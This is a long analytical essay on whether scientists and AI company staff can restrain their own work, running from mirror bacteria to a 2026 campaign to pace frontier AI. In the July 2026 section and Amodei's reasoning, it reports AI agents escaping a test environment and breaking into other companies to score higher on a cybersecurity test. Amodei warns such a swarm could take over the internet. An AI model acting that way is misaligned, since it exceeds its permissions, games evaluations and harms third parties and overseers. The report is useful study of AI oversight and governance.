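Almost everyone agrees that mirror bacteria should not be made, but they disagree about whether research should also stop short of a mirror ribosome. Adamala thinks it should, because the remaining steps from a ribosome to a living cell would, in her view, be fairly straightforward. Speakers at a National Academies workshop also disagreed about this. Giving up the bacterium would cost almost nothing, but the ribosome might be worth a great deal to drug companies, and Zhu has already spent a decade working on it.

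### Agreeing before there is a market

Cuéllar and colleagues argue for acting early by comparing mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. Diplomats began trying to control nuclear weapons only after the United States had used them, when several countries did not want to give up the option. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, so acting now would not require anyone to give one up. Cuéllar and colleagues also think mirror bacteria offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage.

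Scientists may have agreed on mirror bacteria mainly because there was little money to be made, rather than because they acted early. Investors may have stayed away for the same reason, in which case scientists could have agreed fairly easily at any time. Recombinant DNA is better evidence for acting early, because it had obvious commercial promise and biologists still agreed before the race to make insulin began.

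The flu pause shows that the absence of a market is not enough to make researchers give up a line of work. Fouchier and Kawaoka were unlikely to get rich from their viruses, but the research was central to their careers and they thought it could save lives. Adamala and Glass could give up mirror cells and still build ordinary synthetic ones. Researchers probably find it much easier to abandon a project when they have something nearly as good to do instead.

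The high cost of the work also helps the norm hold. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to create mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few organizations could pay for that, so a refusal by the largest funders would be hard to get around. If the price falls as the UN's advisers expect, the norm will have to restrain many more people, and its supporters want laws in place before then.

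### Whether AI has missed its chance

For AI as a whole, the best time for a pause has almost certainly passed. Companies already sell the technology to enormous numbers of people, and investors have funded the next generation of models before it is built. AI's benefits are also much larger than those of mirror bacteria, so stopping would mean giving up something people want. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that AI is one of the fields in which policymakers are now "playing catch-up".

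The commercial work in mirror biology is also easier to separate from the dangerous work than it is in AI. A company can sell a mirror protein without making a mirror bacterium. AI companies usually make a model more useful by making it more capable, which also makes it more dangerous, so they cannot easily give up the dangerous work and keep the business.

There is more hope for voluntary limits on kinds of AI that have no customers yet. In October 2025, thousands of people could sign a statement against building superintelligence because nobody sells it. No company yet depends on AI that designs and trains its successors without human direction. Researchers could try to agree on limits to such systems now, while companies would lose only future profits by giving them up. They would need a rule about as clear as "do not make a mirror bacterium".

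But full automation of AI research is more like the mirror ribosome than the mirror bacterium, because the steps toward it are useful in themselves. Companies benefit from having AI write code or run experiments, for example, even before they sell anything. Biologists have not agreed on a limit for work on the ribosome, even though it is years away and no company yet earns money from it. AI researchers would have to agree on a similar limit while their employers were already doing the work it would restrict.

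## Pledges and publication norms among AI researchers, 2017 to early 2026

AI researchers began trying to limit their own work when the most capable systems still had few customers and agreement should have been easiest. From 2017 they signed principles, pledges and open letters, and in 2019 several laboratories withheld language models because one company had done so. Some of these norms changed behavior, but others only recorded opinions. From about 2023, companies made the promises that most influenced frontier AI.

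### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, the conference center where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants drew up 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of them supported. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, signed the resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

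The fifth principle, on avoiding races, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves itself recursively. The principles do not define corner-cutting or specify how strict the measures must be, so a company could rush a model to market and sincerely believe it was complying. They also do nothing to offset the rewards of winning, which *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) lists as money, prestige and market power.

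Blue and Hogan note that the biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments first and then met to discuss the conditions for resuming. The Future of Life Institute held its meeting first and asked for a pause only in 2023, when companies already had products to protect. Blue and Hogan also see the principles from that meeting as a way for industry to keep control of regulation. That may have been one effect, but few governments were planning to regulate AI in 2017, so companies had little regulation to prevent.

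OpenAI made a more definite promise in its 2018 charter: if a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company that wants to keep racing can easily decide that no rival qualifies. No company is known to have delayed a model because of the charter or the race-avoidance principle.

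### GPT-2 and the laboratories that followed OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and the largest had 1.5 billion. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, so withholding the other three broke a norm of openness. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media. OpenAI released those versions in May, August and November, looking for signs of misuse before each release.

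Academic specialists in language mostly disapproved of how OpenAI released GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Some researchers also resented that journalists had been able to try the model before they could.

OpenAI had no authority over other laboratories, but several followed its example. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on interviews with the people involved, Shevlane reports that the start-up Hugging Face promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, held back its own model even though it thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the model, a decision that an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.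 Google, Microsoft and Facebook also quietly withheld some models.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built what he thought was a copy of the full GPT-2. He announced that he would release it on July 1 and invited people to change his mind. OpenAI staff talked to him for an hour without persuading him. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligence safe, told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous. Leahy agreed and did not release the model. He gave up little, since his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, as *The Hacker Learns to Trust* points out.

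In August two master's students at Brown University released a working copy of the full-size model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the computing cost at about $50,000. They argued that if two students with no experience of language modeling could copy the model, many other people could too, and that defenders needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. A month later the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, arguing that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums could not prevent misuse.

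Google had given free computing to both Leahy and the Brown students. One of the students told Shevlane that Google's cloud team wanted to show how easily its chips could train large models. The team asked the students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. A supplier of computing can act as a gatekeeper, but Google had a commercial reason to help people break a norm that its own researchers were starting to follow.

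OpenAI released the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse and saying that it had kept to its original plan. However, an employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Willison (2024) wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20.

The staged release changed conduct at OpenAI and elsewhere for up to nine months. Most of the companies cooperated, and university students were the first to release a full-size copy, which complicates the idea that researchers can agree where companies cannot. Shevlane thinks corporate structure helped, because companies review papers before publication, employ lawyers and publicists who worry about scandal, and can tell their researchers what to do. One doctoral student said that a laboratory paying someone $200,000 a year could expect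 them to follow its norms, but that nobody could impose norms on academics scattered across many institutions.

But the companies gave up very little, since hardly anyone was selling such models in 2019. When Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered it online, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

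### Attempts at shared publication rules

OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would prompt the field to agree on what it should publish. In March 2019 it helped the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the largest AI companies, host a dinner on the subject. The guests could not agree whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) found the field's norms fragmented and often contradictory.

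The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which followed two years of meetings, made six recommendations, including that authors discuss the possible consequences of their work and that conferences review risky papers separately. It also acknowledged that some researchers did not consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their work, and that those who did feel responsible disagreed about what to do.

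In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examined 1,898 papers and found that 90 percent had one, while the rest used the conference's option to declare the question not applicable. Authors had good reason to comply, because a statement took only a few paragraphs and omitting it might have kept their paper from being published.

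Reviewers could also flag a paper as ethically troubling. Thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. Four of these were rejected, and seven needed revised impact statements or the removal of problematic data, according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. The conference had the kind of power over authors that journals had over physicists in 1940, but it had no such power over a company that announced its model in a blog post and sold it online.

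### When secrecy became good business

OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not reveal the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" in its technical report. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected that to change. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

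Secrecy can still make people safer, whatever the motive, because careless or malicious developers find it harder to copy an unpublished method. But a company concerned mainly with safety would hide only how to build a dangerous model, while sharing what it knew about the model's failures and letting independent researchers study it before public release. If competition were the main concern, the company would hide whatever its rivals could use and sell access as widely as possible.

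OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 under an agreement that barred commercial use, but it put GPT-4 on sale the day it announced the model. It had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and published a long account of the model's dangers, so safety was a real motive. Even so, its conduct fits Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety as a reason for withholding GPT-4's technical details.

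By 2023, companies had commercial reasons to withhold research, so the norm of withholding it is weak evidence of whether scientists can resist commercial pressure. The norm has also made other kinds of restraint harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has slowed down if it keeps its methods and computing budget secret.

### Autonomous weapons and Google's principle

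In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill people without a human decision. Signatories promised not to take part in or support developing, making, trading or using them. Conn (2018) counted more than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals among the signatories. Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Elon Musk all signed. Fortune (2018) reported that the signatories wanted governments to pass laws against these weapons and promised to hold themselves to a high standard in the meantime.

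In 2018, Google's employees won a related promise from the company. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, through which Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some required certifications. This is the clearest case so far of AI researchers and their colleagues getting a large company to give up business.

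Google dropped the weapons and surveillance clauses on February 4, 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which referred to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026).

Some staff still opposed military work. Nover reported that about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5 percent of its employees, signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the Maven petition also had the support of roughly 5 percent. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the company's incentives seem to have changed more than the share of employees willing to object. Maven was a small contract Google could easily do without. By 2025 military work was a growing business, and Google's competitors wanted it too.

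In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and DeepMind staff in Britain responded by trying to unionize, according to Fortune (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist who had tried to prevent the deal, resigned. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had both signed the 2018 pledge and should have explained how they could stay, renounced the pledge, or left. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the weak contract that he did not, though Turner cannot know what Dean said in private. Nobody was responsible for asking the signatories to account for themselves, so they could stay silent with few consequences.

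Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered a $100 million Pentagon contest in early 2026 to develop drone swarms that obey voice commands, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, treats this as a reversal of the pledge Musk had signed. Entering the contest goes against the spirit of the pledge, but the signatories had left room for Musk to argue that a person giving orders by voice is still making the decision to kill.

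Google had also entered the contest and advanced, then withdrew in February. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google apparently still had people who could stop a project on ethical grounds a year after it gave up its written principle.

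### The 2023 letter and the pause that never came

On March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that companies use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts could check, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

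This request was much clearer than the race-avoidance principle, since anyone can tell when six months have passed. The limit on how powerful a model could be was harder to apply. Nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not use it for comparison.

No laboratory announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but OpenAI was following its own schedule, and he criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered xAI shortly before the letter appeared, and the company released its first model that November.

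The biologists who signed the 1974 letter gave up experiments they could have done themselves and asked colleagues to do the same. Few of those who signed the 2023 letter could have stopped a frontier training run, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. The 2023 letter may have helped interest governments in AI risk, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many people, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

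### Whether the request was premature

Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. He compares using those models for such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He is probably right about that kind of research. Researchers would not have learned how to restrain a swarm of agents attacking computer networks from six more months with GPT-4, because no such swarm existed. A short pause would also have let companies buy more chips and move faster afterward.

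The argument is weaker for the other work the signatories had in mind. Amodei's 2026 plan calls for evaluators inside companies, common safety standards, government help with coordination, and ways to verify what other countries are doing. People could have started on all of these in 2023, and some take years. The biologists of 1974 also knew little about the hazard they feared, and they used their moratorium mostly to agree on how to contain it.

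Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, since companies grow more dependent on the work in the meantime. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and is now one of the leaders, so a slowdown that kept everyone's position would suit it better today. Amodei's argument may still be right, but a company can nearly always find a reason why an earlier pause would have been too early.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

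In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its supporters would lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and kept under control, and when the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have since signed.

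The two conditions are almost the same as those the gene-editing summit set for edited babies in 2015, and they are vague in the same way. The statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree or the public has bought in. A company could also keep building more capable models while claiming that none was superintelligent yet.

The superintelligence statement asks for a prohibition that only governments can impose, so it commits its signatories to nothing, whereas the 2018 weapons pledge restricted what its signatories could do themselves. No head of a frontier AI company was among the statement's first signatories. The statement is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence reaches well beyond AI researchers, and the institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted scientists to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it. Neither the statement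 nor this wider public concern restrained the companies.

### Company safety policies and the Seoul commitments

Companies also incorporated some of the researchers' concerns into their own policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. Under the policy, if the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would stop training more capable models until they were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months, which supports Amodei's claim that competitors copy good practice.

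At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organized. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

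Competing companies in several countries promised to stop if they crossed a threshold, but each set its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it, so they had no common limit.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Musk's xAI produced only a draft by the deadline, missed its own date for the final version and published it in August. In the most detailed audit, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. SaferAI graded only the documents, and a company with a good framework might still ignore it.

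Evidence on whether companies followed their commitments is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra filters against biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. The frameworks led some companies to add safeguards, but by early 2026 no company had announced abandoning a model because the risk was intolerable.

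### Anthropic's revised promise

Companies also began to make their promises conditional on competitors' actions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to have outsiders review some of the reports.

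Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not turned the voluntary policies into law, as Anthropic had hoped they would, and the company could not meet some of the hardest security requirements without help. Its main argument was that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

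Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, praised the emphasis on openness but told Time that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage, because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had dropped the promise when it was starting to become expensive. The company had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

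Anthropic's main reason has some merit, since it had no assurance that anyone else would hold back too. But competitors were already racing when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise is meant to be kept even when that becomes difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI could also race each other without violating Anthropic's new policy or OpenAI's, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Anthropic need not delay unless it is ahead.

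### Who could enforce the promises

The norms that changed conduct were all backed by people who could stop a paper, a product or a contract. The conference's organizers had this power at NeurIPS, and company management had it in most of the other cases. Nobody had it for the Asilomar principles or the public letters.

Management can also cancel the limits it enforces. Google kept its weapons principle for less than seven years, and Anthropic kept its original promise for about two and a half. Neither company had to persuade the researchers who had wanted the limit that it was no longer needed. Employees could win a promise by protesting once, but to keep it they would have had to remain a threat for years, while the business they were asking the company to give up kept growing. Turner concluded that people could not rely on insiders' consciences and needed binding contracts, independent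 auditors and eventually laws.

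## The 2026 campaign by AI company staff to slow development

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed the same request. The campaign is the closest thing so far to a test of whether researchers can agree when their companies cannot. Within two months, the heads of the four largest AI companies had said that development should slow, and by December two of those companies had delayed or shelved a model. But the campaign may have slowed AI very little, and much of what followed the request might have happened without the employees.

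### Anthropic's proposal in June

Anthropic made the first move on June 4, when it published a post called *When AI Builds Itself*, which Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. By then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before early 2025. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that safety research and society could keep up.

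Anthropic said a pause would work only if all the leading companies took part and could prove they had slowed. It offered few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In an essay the same month, Amodei complained that the world had only a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" for dealing with fast-growing risks.

### The July statement

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatories, or 1,224 in the version Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

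The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down or ask the government to force one to. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to have a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now.

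The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Researchers at rival companies had reached the same view of a danger without first negotiating who would gain or lose from a slowdown, much as one would expect from the argument for relying on researchers.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Signatories could now see that people at other companies were worried too, and knew that those people could see the same. This can matter because worried people, like those in Granovetter's crowd, may all be waiting for each other to act. But knowing that a competitor's staff are worried doesn't tell a researcher whether any of them would stop work.

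The employees who signed also had little reason to fear punishment from their companies. Amodei signed the statement himself, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The statement is therefore weak evidence that researchers can make a company do something it does not want to do, though it is good evidence that researchers at different companies can agree.

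### Amodei's three steps

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

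His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
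3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, as ABC News reports in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The first step would help outsiders check whether a company had slowed down, but the presence of evaluators would not itself slow development. Only the second and third steps would slow it, and Anthropic cannot take those alone.

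Amodei also limits the second step, warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. He estimates that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, but the benefit he hopes for comes from "an extra year or two" of safety research. By his figures, coordination among democracies would probably not provide enough time unless the United States also lengthened its lead or reached an agreement with China. He supports strict controls on chip exports, which might help lengthen the lead.

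### The other company heads agree

The heads of three competing companies endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

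People who want pacing do not all mean the same thing by it. To Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm this. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be because safety work and monitoring have significant costs, as ABC News reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A company could meet Altman's description by doing more safety work while still going as fast as that work allowed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when developers in a country reach a given level of capability. Under that definition, spending more on safety does not count as pacing if the company still reaches that level on the same date.

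David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposes slowing down, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

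Musk's support was also less firm than it looked. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) says that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly spoke to Trump separately and persuaded him to back away from an oversight body that Hassabis had proposed. The body would have been funded by the industry and would have tested frontier models before release. The three argued that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone could sincerely want slower development and still distrust a regulator funded by competitors. But Musk was not planning for a slower race, since he had told investors in August that his company was aiming to have 20 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2027.

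### Investors and AI pioneers respond

Investors sold shares in chipmakers when markets opened on Monday, September 14. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, AMD fell 4 percent and Micron fell about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose between 1 and 2 percent that morning, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

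Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to Nvidia's dependence on other companies' spending. If progress slowed, he said, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they already had. Amodei made a related point the next day, saying that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing AI could provide (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

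If they are right, financial incentives do not always discourage restraint. A slowdown that everyone joined might raise some companies' profits, although a company that slowed alone would still lose customers to the others. The prospect of higher profits would also give regulators a reason to suspect any private agreement to slow down. However, one day of trading is weak evidence, because investors were also worried about oil prices and interest rates that morning. Luria himself doubted that the slowdown was real, because no company had announced a halt to training.

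Two weeks later, a group of researchers and policy experts warned that AI which automated its own improvement could make a year's progress in weeks. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they thought this far from certain, since shortages of computing power or diminishing returns might prevent it. They asked for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. This went further than the July statement, but both groups asked for the means to stop without asking anyone to stop now.

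### What the companies had done by December

Embedded evaluators came first, in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Altman had called the idea great and promised to follow. In November, OpenAI named four organizations, including METR, that would work inside the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies therefore kept a specific promise within about two months, but the promise did not require either of them to slow down.

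OpenAI also postponed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in late September, as technology executives were meeting Trump at the White House (The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026)). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only weeks for a new flagship. A company can also keep learning from a model it has decided not to sell.

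Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

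Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches and promised to try a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He sees this as a way to separate the ordinary use of AI in research, which has gone on for years, from AI that builds its successors with no human involvement.

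The waiting period is one of five parts of the law Amodei proposes in his second essay. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. He does not want this law to stop states from passing stronger ones or to protect companies from being sued. Anthropic intends its own limits as first steps toward the same rules, but it can drop them at any time until such a law passes.

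These limits did not deter investors. Anthropic had gone public on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have helped, but investors evidently did not think the delay would seriously harm the company. OpenAI may have made the larger financial sacrifice by postponing its own listing beyond 2026. Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But it can still go public later, when it might be worth more or less.

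### Why a six-week delay may buy only days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group uses a computer model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. It runs the model with and without a given restriction and compares when AI would reach certain milestones. Many inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of answers, and the group reports the median.

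The result is so small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still invent better methods, run experiments and improve existing models, and they can use what they learn when training starts in January. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them in the meantime.

The estimate depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up the research. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a new model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6 percent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If the new model would make research 50 percent faster, the company loses 21 days' work at the old pace, which takes 14 days to make up at the new one. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the delay.

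The 14-day waiting period is shorter but could cause more delay, because it would apply after every new model instead of to a single training run. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic used it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

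Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. The company could honestly keep the promise while using a series of slightly better models in its research without waiting.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He is measuring what Anthropic gives up, not how much later the danger arrives, as Lifland is. Both may be right about the next product, which could reach customers six weeks late. But if the company's research falls only days behind, it gives up little of its long-term position. The world may gain even less time than Lifland estimates if another company is close enough to reach the same capabilities first.

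### Critics who want much more

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, prominent critics published a statement condemning what they called its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors as a competitive advantage. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

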